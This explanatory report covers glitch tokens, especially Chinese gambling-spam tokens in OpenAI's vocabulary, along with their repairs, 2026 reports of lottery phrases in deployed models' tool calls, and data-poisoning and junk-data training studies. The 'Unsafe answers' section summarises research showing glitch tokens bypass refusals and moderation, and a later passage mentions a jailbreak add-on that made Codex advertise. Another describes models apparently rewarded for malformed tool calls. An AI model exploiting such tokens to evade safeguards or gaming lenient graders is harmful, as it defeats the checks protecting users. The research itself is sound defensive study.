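Finke then took the 50 Chinese tokens with the largest embeddings and asked five models to translate each one and name its language, four times per token. The published results cover 49 tokens.

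| Model | Right all four times | Right two or three times | Right once | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 6 | 7 | 32 |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 10 | 3 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 13 | 6 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 6 | 7 | 26 |

Claude 4, which has a different vocabulary, answered correctly every time, so the phrases are not especially hard to translate. A model with OpenAI's vocabulary receives each phrase as a single token, so it can't work out the meaning from the characters. If GPT-5 translates such a token correctly, the token almost certainly appeared in its training data.

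A failure is weaker evidence, since a token can appear a few times in training without the model learning much about it. All five models failed every time on 11 of the tokens. At least four of those are slogans with a stray word attached, such as "and" at the beginning or "how" at the end. Such a token occurs only where the text contains that exact string, so it might be rare even in training data with many gambling pages.

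Finke also looked for the source of the phrases and found that the models tended to recognise those with more search hits on GitHub, a code-sharing site (rank correlation 0.448). This fits the suggestion that GPT-5 learned the phrases from published blocklists, but GitHub also hosts some spam, and a phrase that is common there is probably common elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues took the associations between polluted tokens as a sign of spam pages. Blocklists could also explain these associations, because they put the same phrases next to each other.

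### Most glitch tokens are not spam

The Llama 3 vocabulary has only six polluted Chinese tokens of three or more characters. But in *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every entry in that vocabulary on Llama-3.1-8B and found 22,026 glitch tokens.

Many of these tokens are fragments of English words, like "ingo" from "bingo". In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, "Rastructure" is a glitch token, while "Infrastructure" is a normal one. The fragment rarely appears alone in training data. Finke found that GPT-4o spelled "CHANTABILITY" as "Chanceability". The token is the end of "MERCHANTABILITY", a legal term that appears in capitals in software licences.

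Other under-trained tokens have more varied origins. Land and Bartolo found usernames in GPT-2's vocabulary, long non-English words in Llama 2's, translations of "stock photos" in Gemma's, and fragments of a Japanese university's name in that of a model adapted for Japanese. StarCoder2's tokenizer contains several Swiss German words from a single file of solutions to a word game.

Estimates of how many tokens a model barely learned depend heavily on the test. Tang and colleagues ask a model to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters, and they call it a glitch token if the model gets any one of these wrong. By that standard, 12% to 20% of the tokens in each vocabulary are glitch tokens, compared with Land and Bartolo's estimate of 0.1% to 1%. Llama-3.1-8B failed only the counting test on a quarter of its glitch tokens. Models often miscount letters in words they know well, so the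 model probably learned some of these tokens well. Land and Bartolo undercount, because they test only the most suspicious 2% of tokens and require near-total failure.

Glitch tokens are also fairly common in ordinary text. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) examined three real-world datasets totaling more than 700 million tokens and classified more than 2% of the tokens as glitch tokens.

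Most encounters with glitch tokens seem harmless. Tang and colleagues ran ten models on four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token. In the 489 cases where they could replace the token with a better encoding, accuracy rose only from 66.1% to 66.7%.

The failures are much more common when the answer depends on the token itself. Tang and colleagues randomly sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and gave the models three tasks: answering a question about something with the token in its name, copying a sentence that contained the token, and completing a program that used it as a name. For 70.7% of the tokens, the model failed at least one task. So a polluted token should matter little in a conversation that only mentions it, but it could matter a lot if someone asks what a gambling phrase on a hacked website means.

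### Four ways to repair glitch tokens

*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), the earliest of four published repairs, monitors a model's internal signals while the model is running and corrects those that look abnormal.

GlitchEdit changes the token's embedding once, in advance. It mixes the faulty embedding with those of up to ten nearby normal tokens, tries different proportions, and keeps a mixture only if the model then behaves correctly. The rest of the model stays the same, but in models that use one embedding for both input and output, the edit also affects what the model writes.

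Fan, Li and Li's *GlitchCleaner* instead adds a small trained module to the model. A gate switches the module on for known glitch tokens and is supposed to keep it off otherwise.

GlitchPatch, released in October 2026, replaces glitch tokens with normal tokens that spell the same text, and leaves the model unchanged. Splitting a glitch token can help a model recognize a word. For example, one model described "fortawesome" as a fort-building game when the word was a single glitch token, but correctly described it as a library of icons when the name was written with a space.

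Tang and colleagues tried to repair glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B by deleting the tokenizer rules that join smaller pieces into those tokens. This repaired 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 10% and 6% of the normal ones, so both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before. For example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also stopped the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure".

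GlitchPatch therefore lets the tokenizer finish and then replaces only the glitch token's number. To choose the replacement, it searches for every way of writing the same text with normal tokens, narrows these down to eight promising splits and tries each of them on 12 small tests of repeating, spelling and counting. If the model already passed some of the tests with the original token, the score of a split is

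*fixed*/12 − 2 × *broken*/*passed* − 0.02 × *added*/8

where *fixed* is the number of failed tests that the model now passes, *broken* is the number of passed tests that it now fails, *passed* is the number it passed originally, and *added* is the number of extra tokens.

Suppose a model passes 3 of the 12 tests with the original token. A split that fixes six tests, breaks none and adds one token scores 0.50. A split that fixes eight but breaks one scores about zero, because the penalty for the lost test cancels the gain. GlitchPatch accepts only splits that score above 0.05, and the highest-scoring split must also pass further tests with different wording.

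Tang and colleagues compared all four repairs on ten models. The figures are averages, except for the number of tokens broken, which is a total out of about 1.6 million normal tokens.

| Repair | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Hours to prepare | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 382 | 2.2 | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 182 | 4.3 | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 713 | 10.4 | about 1% |
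| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 0 | 0.9 | under 0.1% |

The comparison calls for some caution because the team that ran it also designed GlitchPatch and GlitchEdit. GlitchProber's own paper reports an average repair rate of 50.06%, twice the rate in the table, although it covers different models and may use a different definition of a glitch token. The order of the four methods stayed the same when Tang and colleagues counted only tokens that the models could not repeat.

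The success of GlitchPatch is some of the best evidence that tokenization causes many of these failures, because GlitchPatch changes only how the text is split, while the model and the text stay the same. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4-turbo gives weaker evidence because they differ in many ways besides their vocabularies. The right split is not obvious, since always splitting a token into the two pieces the tokenizer had merged to form it fixed only 38% to 44% of glitch tokens in the three models tested. A split can fail even when the pieces are familiar if the model handles that combination of them badly.

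GlitchPatch could not repair 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B because they had no usable split, mostly because they were already single bytes or other very short units. It also works only on a model's input, so it would not stop a model from writing a lottery slogan on its own, as Codex did.

### Unsafe answers

Much of the same team had already studied whether glitch tokens weaken refusals. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, report that simple methods of exploiting these tokens easily bypass safety mechanisms. Tokens that work against one model can also work against models from other families, including commercial ones, and against moderation systems. The team told nine affected companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about its findings.

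On average, 96.36% of the models' outputs in these tests were unsafe before repair with GlitchEdit and 2.87% after. Both figures cover only attacks that use glitch tokens, so they don't measure what share of glitch tokens are dangerous or how often models answer harmful requests in general.

In the *GlitchPatch* experiments, the rate of unsafe answers was much lower when the glitch tokens were chosen at random. For each of three models, Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 harmful requests and put a randomly drawn glitch token in each. Another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judged the answers, and the table shows the percentage it rated unsafe.

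| Model | No repair | GlitchProber | GlitchCleaner | GlitchEdit | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9 | 28.3 | 21.4 | 12.7 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1 | 19.6 | 14.1 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Average | 23.4 | 21.2 | 15.6 | 8.8 | 6.1 |

The 96.36% figure comes from work on deliberate exploitation, and an attacker would pick the tokens and methods that work best. That selection could explain much of the gap between this figure and the 23.4% from the random sample, though a different mix of models could also contribute. The random sample is probably the better guide for someone who types a glitch token by accident, and even then the figure applies only if the person is making a harmful request.

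Tang and colleagues did not test the same requests without glitch tokens, so the 23.4% includes requests that the models would have answered anyway. The GlitchPatch column partly makes up for this. The repair leaves the wording of each request unchanged, so the drop from 23.4% to 6.1% must come from how the model receives the token. The exact size of the remaining risk is less certain, because the judge agreed with human annotators on 93% of a sample of 100 answers, and most of the remaining 6.1% could be the judge's mistakes.

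A token that a model can't spell doesn't necessarily weaken its refusals. In these three models, GlitchCleaner fixed about 73% of glitch tokens and GlitchEdit only about 60%, yet GlitchEdit reduced unsafe answers far more. Perhaps only some glitch tokens cause unsafe answers, or GlitchEdit affects refusals in some other way.

Land and Bartolo suggest that under-trained tokens can get around safeguards by pushing a model outside the range of text it was trained on. Safety training probably contains very few refusals of requests containing such tokens, so the model has to generalise from requests that look quite different to it.

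That mechanism would apply equally to gambling slogans and fragments of code, but the tests don't separate the two or break down results by language. Hardly any of Llama's glitch tokens are Chinese spam, so nearly all of Llama-3.1-70B's unsafe answers must have involved other kinds of tokens.

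## Reports of gambling text and language switching in deployed models

OpenAI's models often fail to repeat or explain a spam token that someone types. In 2026, users also reported that the models wrote spam phrases unprompted, in work unrelated to gambling. Most cases involved a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to do something, such as edit a file or save a phone number.

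### Reports from January to October 2026

On 23 January an automated telephone assistant running on GPT-5.2 saved a caller's number correctly, then added 乐盈, two characters that read like the name of a gambling brand. The forum post *Gpt-5.2 is not following the specified response format, and includes weird tokens* lists other stray text that followed valid commands. Only some of it was Chinese spam, and the rest included Thai, Georgian, Armenian and Khmer fragments and pieces of program code. When the company used GPT-5.2 to grade its calls, the stray text caused the grader to produce an endless run of invisible formatting characters, which GPT-4.1 never did.

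The company had set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. At that setting a model should always output its most probable next token, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the extra phrases.

Ryan_Rosztoczy1's thread began four days later, according to *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT* (Pinheiro, 2026). Codex had put gambling phrases into its messages and into a file, and the user noticed those in the file only while undoing an edit. The Japanese test plan with the Armenian word followed in the same thread on 20 February. The user who posted it tried the task on the older GPT-5.2 version of Codex, which wrote no Chinese, and reported that the problem appeared only in long conversations. The logged input was 37,759 tokens, only 15% of the model's limit.

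Also in February, a developer asked GPT-5.2-chat-latest to call a tool, but the model wrote a string of Chinese gambling names and some Thai. It then repeated the tool's name until the developer restarted the server, and the developer had to pay for the extra text. ChatGPT could not translate the Chinese, but Google's Gemini could. The same log appears in the main thread and in *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, so the two posts describe one case. In an undated bug report, *今天用发现了广告,多个codex acp反代的模型的思考中存在*, 船长 wrote that casino and lottery phrases appeared in the reasoning of two Codex versions in Alma, a third-party app, and ended the conversation.

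OpenAI had launched GPT-5.4 by March, and companies that used it with customers complained about it. The thread *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* describes a model that printed someone's insurance details among Thai and Chinese phrases instead of running the tool to record them. A second company in the thread said the same fault was affecting its clients. In *Agent says transitions calls aloud and speaks Chinese instead of transitioning*, rodrigo.christiansen described telephone agents that read lottery names aloud to callers instead of moving to the next stage of the call.

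Scheduled tasks in Codex had a milder version of the problem. *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* describes a task that ran normally, but Codex then added internal scheduling data and lottery words to its report. Pinheiro dates OpenAI's first public acknowledgement to 24 July, after complaints of this kind. OpenAI said it expected future model updates to solve the problem, according to 爱范儿's *为什么 ChatGPT 总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site.

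From August, the phrases also appeared in the titles ChatGPT gives to conversations. One title about Sisyphus and happiness ended with "entertainment manager". According to the article, such titles became rarer in September, and spam had almost disappeared from the answers. But on 16 October Pinheiro, who was writing to ChatGPT in Portuguese, received a notification containing 彩在线, which can mean "lottery online". OpenAI had released GPT-6 by then. It has not said which model writes titles or notifications, so none of these reports clearly involves GPT-6.

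### Inside a failed tool call

OpenAI (2025) documents the message format of its gpt-oss models, and judging by the logs, its commercial models seem to use a similar one. A message starts with a header that names the sender, the channel and, for a tool call, the tool. The three channels are "final" for answers to the user, "analysis" for reasoning and "commentary" for most tool calls. Control tokens separate the parts of a message. Software uses these tokens to decide what to display and what to run, so it treats a tool call without them as ordinary text.

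The log of 20 February matches this format almost part by part.

| Part of the message | Correct form | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| End of the last message, start of the next | Control tokens | A run of plus and hash signs |
| Sender | "assistant" | "assistant" |
| Tool | The tool's name | The tool's name |
| Start of the channel | Control token | Nothing visible |
| Channel | "commentary" | The Armenian word for "commentary" |
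| Start of the data type | Control token | "Win the lottery every day" plus "cannot", in Chinese |
| Data type | "json" | "json" |
| Start of the content | Control token | A line break |
| Content | The command | The command, correctly written |

The model produced the right command and put everything in the right order. Only the control tokens and the channel name were wrong. The plus and hash signs appeared before the lottery phrase, so the phrase can't have caused the failure. The log records the whole passage as part of the final answer, which explains why the programmer saw it.

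The model seems to have been writing substitutes for tokens that it could not or did not emit. This is an inference, since nobody outside OpenAI has seen the probabilities behind the log, but other logs support it. The first log in the thread has the Telugu word for "comment" with the English ending "ary", next to the name of a tool. The Alma log has the same hybrid with a Georgian beginning. Two of ChatGPT's odd titles are similar. One, about filling in a level of education, ended with an Armenian stem meaning "level", and the other, about creating a comic, continued with the Kannada word for "picture".

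The substitution was not consistent. The telephone agents' output and one line of the Alma log contain "commentary" in plain English, so OpenAI's software can't have been blocking the word everywhere. Control tokens were missing more consistently. In the chat titles and the January telephone calls, the stray text appeared where the model should have ended its message, which also requires a control token.

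### Why the substitutes were lottery phrases

If something prevents a model from writing its preferred token, the remaining probabilities have to add up to 100% again. With *p*(*t*) as the original probability of a token *t*, and *p*(blocked) as that of the missing token, the new probability is

*p*(*t*) / (1 − *p*(blocked))

Suppose the model gives a control token a probability of 99.9% and a lottery phrase 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. Without the control token, the phrase's probability rises to 0.04/0.1, or 40%. At a temperature of zero, the model would choose the phrase every time if no other token had a higher probability.

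Training also does little to rank the other tokens sensibly, because they receive hardly any correction once the control token has 99.9% of the probability. Tokens that the model barely learned could therefore rank near the top among them.

The stray text looks more like vocabulary entries than passages from a casino's website. The lottery slogan often ends with an irrelevant word, such as "cannot" or "how", and OpenAI's vocabulary contains slogans with such endings. Three unrelated users received the same Thai string, an opening bracket followed by "read the full text". The Alma log includes "numerusform", a tag from software translation files, and a fragment of Abkhaz, the language of the word that GPT-5 could not repeat.

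爱范儿 proposes that the spam tokens are meaningless to the model and that it produces them when it fails to stop at the end of a title. "Meaningless" may be too strong, since GPT-5 can translate many of them. The number of spam tokens also doesn't explain why they are so prominent, because a completely random choice from the vocabulary would almost never produce a polluted Chinese token.

Contaminated tokenizer data therefore probably explains part of this behavior, since it produced single tokens for whole slogans, which the model can write in one step. The reports are weaker evidence that the model's own training data contained spam pages. GPT-5.2-chat named one lottery brand after another, but it could have learned to do so from either blocklists or spam pages.

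Some of the Thai text is also about money. One log contains "free money" and another "receive baht". Nobody in the threads checked whether these phrases are single tokens. If they are, OpenAI's vocabulary contains Thai gambling slogans as well as Chinese ones.

### The decoding bug of 2025

Nothing so far explains why the control tokens were missing. One possibility is a fault in decoding, the step in which software picks a token from the model's probabilities. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a common technique, called constrained decoding or constrained sampling, in which the software rules out every token that would break a required format. A mistake in the rules could exclude the correct token and force the model to continue with another.

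*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) described OpenAI's week-long investigation of complaints about Codex. The investigation found a software bug that led to token sequences unlike those the model had seen in training, after which the model sometimes changed languages mid-sentence. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The report, dated 31 October 2025, said that a fix would reach users within days.

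That bug probably doesn't explain the reports from 2026. The fix came almost three months before the first of them, and the output was different. In OpenAI's example, Codex's explanation of some code switches from English to Korean, but the Korean text continues the explanation and gives usable advice. The lottery phrases contribute nothing to the task. They also tend to appear at the boundaries of messages, while the Korean text begins in the middle of an answer.

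A related bug remains plausible. The developer who used GPT-5.2-chat had limited the model to zero tool calls while asking it to make one, and had turned off simultaneous calls. After removing both settings, the developer could not reproduce the problem. If OpenAI's software enforced the limit by forbidding the control tokens for a tool call, the model would have had to write something else. But the developer wondered whether the problem had stopped then by coincidence, and the other posters do not mention such a limit. One of the companies using GPT-5.4 had also turned off simultaneous calls, though this setting is common.

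The insurance log contains another small clue, a comma just before the data's closing bracket, which JSON does not allow. Ronacher explains that the control token before the data type can make the software enforce valid JSON from that point. If the token was missing, the software may never have started checking, so the error could have gotten through. The poster could also have introduced the error by deleting a private detail before publishing the log.

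A decoding bug and a model failure would look much the same in these logs. In a decoding bug, the model gives the control token a high probability but the software removes it. In a model failure, the model gives the token too low a probability, perhaps because the conversation is long or unlike its training examples. OpenAI could distinguish the two by checking the probabilities at the point of failure. Its promise that future models would solve the problem is weak evidence of a model failure, since fixing a software bug would not require a new model.

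### Encoding errors, hacking and hidden advertising

One participant in the GPT-5.4 thread blamed a text-encoding error in the company's own program. In *Codex converting non-English strings to gibberish*, several users do report that Codex corrupts text in their files, but they describe damage to existing text, while the lottery phrases appeared in projects that contained no Chinese. Scrambled bytes would also be extremely unlikely to form correctly spelled gambling slogans, let alone the same ones for several companies.

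None of the posts offers evidence that hackers planted the text, though a user who suddenly saw casino names could reasonably suspect it. The GPT-5.2-chat developer used two-factor authentication, found no sign of a break-in and had not enabled web search, and the logged instructions to the model contained no Chinese. Retell AI, whose software runs rodrigo.christiansen's telephone agents, found none of the phrases in its code and attributed them to OpenAI's model by elimination, although it had not yet examined the model's raw output. A hacker would have had to break into many unrelated companies and plant similar fragments in each, or break into OpenAI itself.

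By April the phrases were familiar enough in China that users could take them as a sign that a model was really GPT. 爱范儿 describes a programmer who bought access to GPT through a reseller and feared the service had been hacked because it kept producing lottery advertisements. Other forum members congratulated the programmer on receiving the genuine model.

Another user suspected that OpenAI was testing covert advertising. The phrases seem poorly suited to advertising, which needs to reach people who might respond. They had no links, came with stray words attached and broke products that OpenAI's customers were paying for. However, people can deliberately use an AI assistant to advertise. *Скачали джейлбрейк для Codex?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that an add-on package changed Codex's instructions and made it promote another company's service in reply to a simple greeting.

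### Goblins and a reward signal

Odd language can also come from the later stages of training, without any spam. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigated why OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

OpenAI found that 66.7% of mentions of goblins were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, although these made up only 2.5% of all responses. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other response. During training, a reward signal meant to encourage this personality had favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, probably helped by the reuse of the models' own answers as training examples.

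OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and still showed the behavior. The same may apply to the lottery phrases, because a training fault found in one model can persist in the next.

Training probably didn't reward gambling slogans directly, because they replaced parts of a technical format instead of appearing in fluent metaphors that a grader might enjoy, as the goblins did. Training could still have contributed indirectly if it rewarded badly formed tool calls. Ronacher suspects this happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, which sometimes add invented fields when they request a file edit. In one user's session, Opus 4.8 did so about 20% of the time. Ronacher thinks the models may have trained with software that silently repairs such mistakes, so they received a reward anyway.

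The Claude errors also occur at a boundary, just after the model has correctly written the text of an edit. But the invented fields have sensible English names such as "requireUnique", and Ronacher mentions no gambling text. Strictly enforcing the format stopped the errors in his tests, and he did not find the same fault in the Codex models he tried. The comparison suggests that an error at a boundary is not enough to produce spam, and that a model's vocabulary and training influence what it writes there.

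### Other companies' models

The closest match from another company concerns Antigravity, Google's programming tool. *And then he became crazy!* (2026) describes a user who received text in several languages, lines of icons and an advertisement for a slot machine called "Vegas Cheese". The post doesn't show which model produced this output or whether the advertisement came from a web page the tool had read.

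Most other reports about Google's products describe language switching or formatting problems and don't mention gambling. *Issue with weird characters appearing* reports that Gemini 2.5 occasionally used a random language when filling in a fixed structure, despite instructions to use English. In *AI Studio Real-time Actions contain Asian language characters*, LukeConnell (2026) describes Asian characters at the end of English text. *Gemini responds with structured / JSON-like output* includes a report that Gemini 3 Flash displayed its private reasoning between tool calls. Google's models therefore seem to have trouble at similar boundaries, but their errors seem to include recognisable spam much less often. The vocabulary of Google's Gemma 1 and 2 contains almost no polluted Chinese tokens, which would fit this pattern if Gemini's vocabulary is similar.

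DeepSeek-V3.1 inserted the ordinary character 极 ("extreme") into code and other text, according to besthub.dev's *Why DeepSeek V3.1 Randomly Inserts the Chinese Character “极”*. One suggested cause is badly cleaned training data. The page also notes that the character's token number is next to that of an ellipsis, but this is a weak explanation because having neighbouring numbers doesn't make a model more likely to mix up two tokens.

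None of the people in these reports was clearly using a low-resource language. They worked mainly in English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese, and Abkhaz appeared only as stray text in the output. One thread title on Google's forum mentions unexpected Bengali phrases, but Bengali has hundreds of millions of speakers. The lack of complaints from speakers of smaller languages is poor evidence that they are unaffected. There are fewer of them to notice a fault, and they may be less likely to report it on an English-language forum. If the model already makes many mistakes in their language, a stray phrase could also be harder to recognise as a separate fault.

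### How common is the problem?

The reports can't show how often these failures happen, because people post about strange answers but not normal ones. rodrigo.christiansen listed seven calls with the lottery phrases but didn't give the total number of calls. Suppose one tool call in 100,000 fails this way. A company that makes 50,000 calls a day would see a failure every two days on average, while a person who makes 20 a day would wait almost 14 years. Most complaints would then come from companies with automated services, even if every call carried the same risk.

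Comparisons between models are unreliable for the same reason. The January company never saw the problem with GPT-4.1, but Retell AI's staff wrote that rodrigo.christiansen had reproduced it with that model. The Japanese programmer saw no fault with GPT-5.2 but tried only one task, and other people reported the same fault in that generation. 爱范儿 noticed a decline in September, which could be due to better models, a filter that discards bad titles, or users no longer posting about a familiar fault.

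OpenAI could measure how often gambling text appears in unrelated conversations by searching its records for gambling phrases, much as it counted mentions of goblins. It has asked users for the identifiers of affected requests, but the only rate of unwanted language switching it has published is for the 2025 bug.

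## Experiments that train models on junk or poisoned text

Counting gambling phrases in a model's answers would show how often they appear, but not which part of the training caused them. To find the cause, researchers train models that differ only in their training data. The most relevant experiments use related kinds of text: low-quality social media posts, abusive forum posts, state propaganda and deliberately poisoned documents.

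### Short, popular posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued the pretraining of four chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on posts from Twitter (now X). They classed a post as junk if it was short (under 30 tokens) and popular (over 500 likes, replies and reposts). They trained the control models on long posts (over 100 tokens) that had received no reactions. Each model was trained on about 1.22 million tokens of posts and then had the same brief training in following English instructions.

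The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B as the share of junk in the mixture rose. The first column of scores is for a model that had the instruction training but no training on posts.

| Test | No posts | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (higher is better) | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding facts in long texts (higher is better) | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
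| Risk on AdvBench (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Risk on HH-RLHF (lower is better) | 57.2 | 63.4 | 61.6 | 68.0 | 70.6 | 70.8 |

Across the four models, junk lowered reasoning, long-text and safety results by an average of more than 0.3 standard deviations compared with the control posts, though an average over so few models is rough. Reasoning declined fairly steadily as the share of junk rose. AdvBench and HH-RLHF are sets of harmful requests, and the AdvBench score hardly changed up to 20% junk, then jumped by 20 points.

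The control posts also made the model less safe. In a second experiment, GPT-4o-mini sorted the posts by quality, without regard to length or popularity. Training on the good posts raised the AdvBench risk from 61.4 to 83.8, and training on the bad ones raised it to 84.4, so nearly all of the increase came from training on tweets of either kind. Quality mattered more on HH-RLHF, where the risk was 61.8 after good posts and 70.2 after bad ones.

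The length of training posts seems to affect refusals more than their popularity does. Xing and colleagues found an AdvBench risk of 89.8 for models trained on short posts and 61.2 for those trained on long ones, regardless of popularity. Training on popular posts gave 71.2, compared with 64.8 for unpopular ones, regardless of length. Popularity had the larger effect on reasoning. Most of the wrong answers to science questions came from models that answered without reasoning first. A model that has learned to do this might also comply with harmful requests immediately, though this is a guess.

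The damage was hard to undo. Xing and colleagues increased instruction training tenfold for the model trained only on junk, but its AdvBench risk still ended 17.4 points worse than the original model's. Further training on clean web text helped less.

The experiment covers mainly English because the team removed every post with a character outside the basic English set, which excludes Chinese, Thai and Russian. Some Indonesian or Swahili posts could have passed, but there are no separate results for them. The finding about control posts may still matter for smaller languages, because developers often add a language to an existing model by continuing its training on web pages in that language. This could weaken refusals even if the pages were clean.

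### Toxic text can make later training work better

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained from scratch several versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They trained every version on the same clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. The table shows how toxic the models' output was on a scale from 0 to 100, with and without various treatments after pretraining.

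| Treatment | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting a model's internal signals away from the pattern associated with toxic text as it generates text. The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained on clean data when neither was treated to reduce toxicity, but less toxic after every treatment. Steering helped most when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, and its benefit shrank at higher percentages.

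Li and colleagues explain this by the way models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so concepts partly share directions. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1, its entanglement is

the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

A concept's entanglement is 1 if another concept uses exactly the same direction and 0 if none overlaps with it. In very small test models, concepts that were rare in the data were the most entangled, and adding examples made them less so. If toxicity shares its direction with harmless concepts, suppressing it damages those concepts too. A model trained on plenty of abusive text can apparently represent toxicity separately from harmless concepts.

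Strong steering still made the model trained with 4chan data considerably worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its average loss from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering raised it only to 2.65.

The same paper includes a small jailbreak test with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, attacks succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the one trained with 10% 4chan. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the two models with strong steering is 15 requests and could be due to chance.

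Gambling spam would probably not help in this way. Developers want to suppress abuse, and a model with a clear concept of abuse is easier to correct. A clear concept of casino slogans might make them easier to suppress, but there is no obvious reason it would help a model refuse to explain how to make a weapon.

### What *Safety Pretraining* changed

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, report that the attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. (The paper's introduction gives 8.3%.) Filtering was only one part of their method:

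- A classifier trained on 10,000 labelled examples scored web pages for safety.
- A language model rewrote harmful pages so that they explained the harm, producing 100 billion tokens.
- The team turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and gives its reasons.
- It then rewrote those dialogues as moral lessons in the style of web articles.
- It marked harmful passages with a special tag, and while the model wrote, the software avoided continuations likely to lead to that tag.

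In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Three of the five measures add text about harmful subjects, so the drop to 8.4% is not evidence that removing bad pages alone makes a model safer. The model also refused somewhat more harmless requests.

Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both keep harmful subjects in the training data, though Maini and colleagues rewrite and label the material while Li and colleagues use raw posts. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which adds reflections on safety to the pretraining text, offers some further support for teaching safety early. In an artificial medical test environment, models trained this way were better at resisting attacks that supply the start of the model's answer than models given reflections only in later training.

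The web text in *Safety Pretraining* came from FineWeb, an English dataset. Repeating the work in Wolof or Tibetan would require a safety classifier for the language and a model that can write it well enough to produce billions of tokens, and the languages whose web pages are filtered worst are the least likely to have either.

### Does text in one language change answers in another?

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested how training on Chinese state media affects a model's answers about China. They further pretrained separate copies of Llama 2 13B on three collections: newspaper articles scripted by the government, other articles from state-controlled newspapers, and ordinary Chinese web pages. All the copies then received the same instruction training, mostly in English. For each of 144 questions about China, the researchers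 used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answer with that of a model not trained on any of the collections, and to judge which was more favourable to the Chinese government.

Llama 2 had been trained on very little Chinese, so Chinese was close to a low-resource language for this model, though it is not one in general. After further training on only 6,400 scripted articles (at most 3.3 million tokens), the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese, compared with about 50% expected if the articles had no effect. The other two collections also made answers more favourable, but less so.

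The scripted articles affected other languages roughly in proportion to the number of tokens those languages share with simplified Chinese. Of these, traditional Chinese was affected most, followed by Japanese and then Korean. Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese were less affected. Answers in English also changed, though less than answers in Chinese. The team found the same overall pattern with Llama 3.1 8B.

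If contaminated text spreads in the same way, Javanese should be more exposed to Indonesian gambling pages than Tibetan is to Chinese ones, because Javanese and Indonesian share an alphabet and many words, while Tibetan has its own script. Nobody has tested this with spam.

When Waight and colleagues translated the later instruction training into Chinese, the scripted articles had less effect on Chinese answers. Later training in a language can therefore counteract some of what a model learned from web pages in that language, but most small languages get very little such training. The articles also changed answers about China much more than answers about other countries. By analogy, gambling pages should affect answers about gambling much more than refusals of dangerous requests.

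Training data contains about as much spam as repeated state text. Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX to state-scripted or state-selected articles. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, because other sites copy the same wording. Zhang and colleagues found that polluted phrases make up 2.14% of the Chinese text in mC4, one of CulturaX's sources. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of documents and the second is a share of text, but it suggests that spam is common enough to have a measurable effect.

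Models also memorise repeated text more easily. Waight and colleagues gave five commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media, and the models completed 3% to almost 10% of them nearly word for word. Messing, a co-author, later reported that newer models complete such phrases at substantially higher rates, so better models are not necessarily less likely to reproduce a slogan repeated on thousands of pages.

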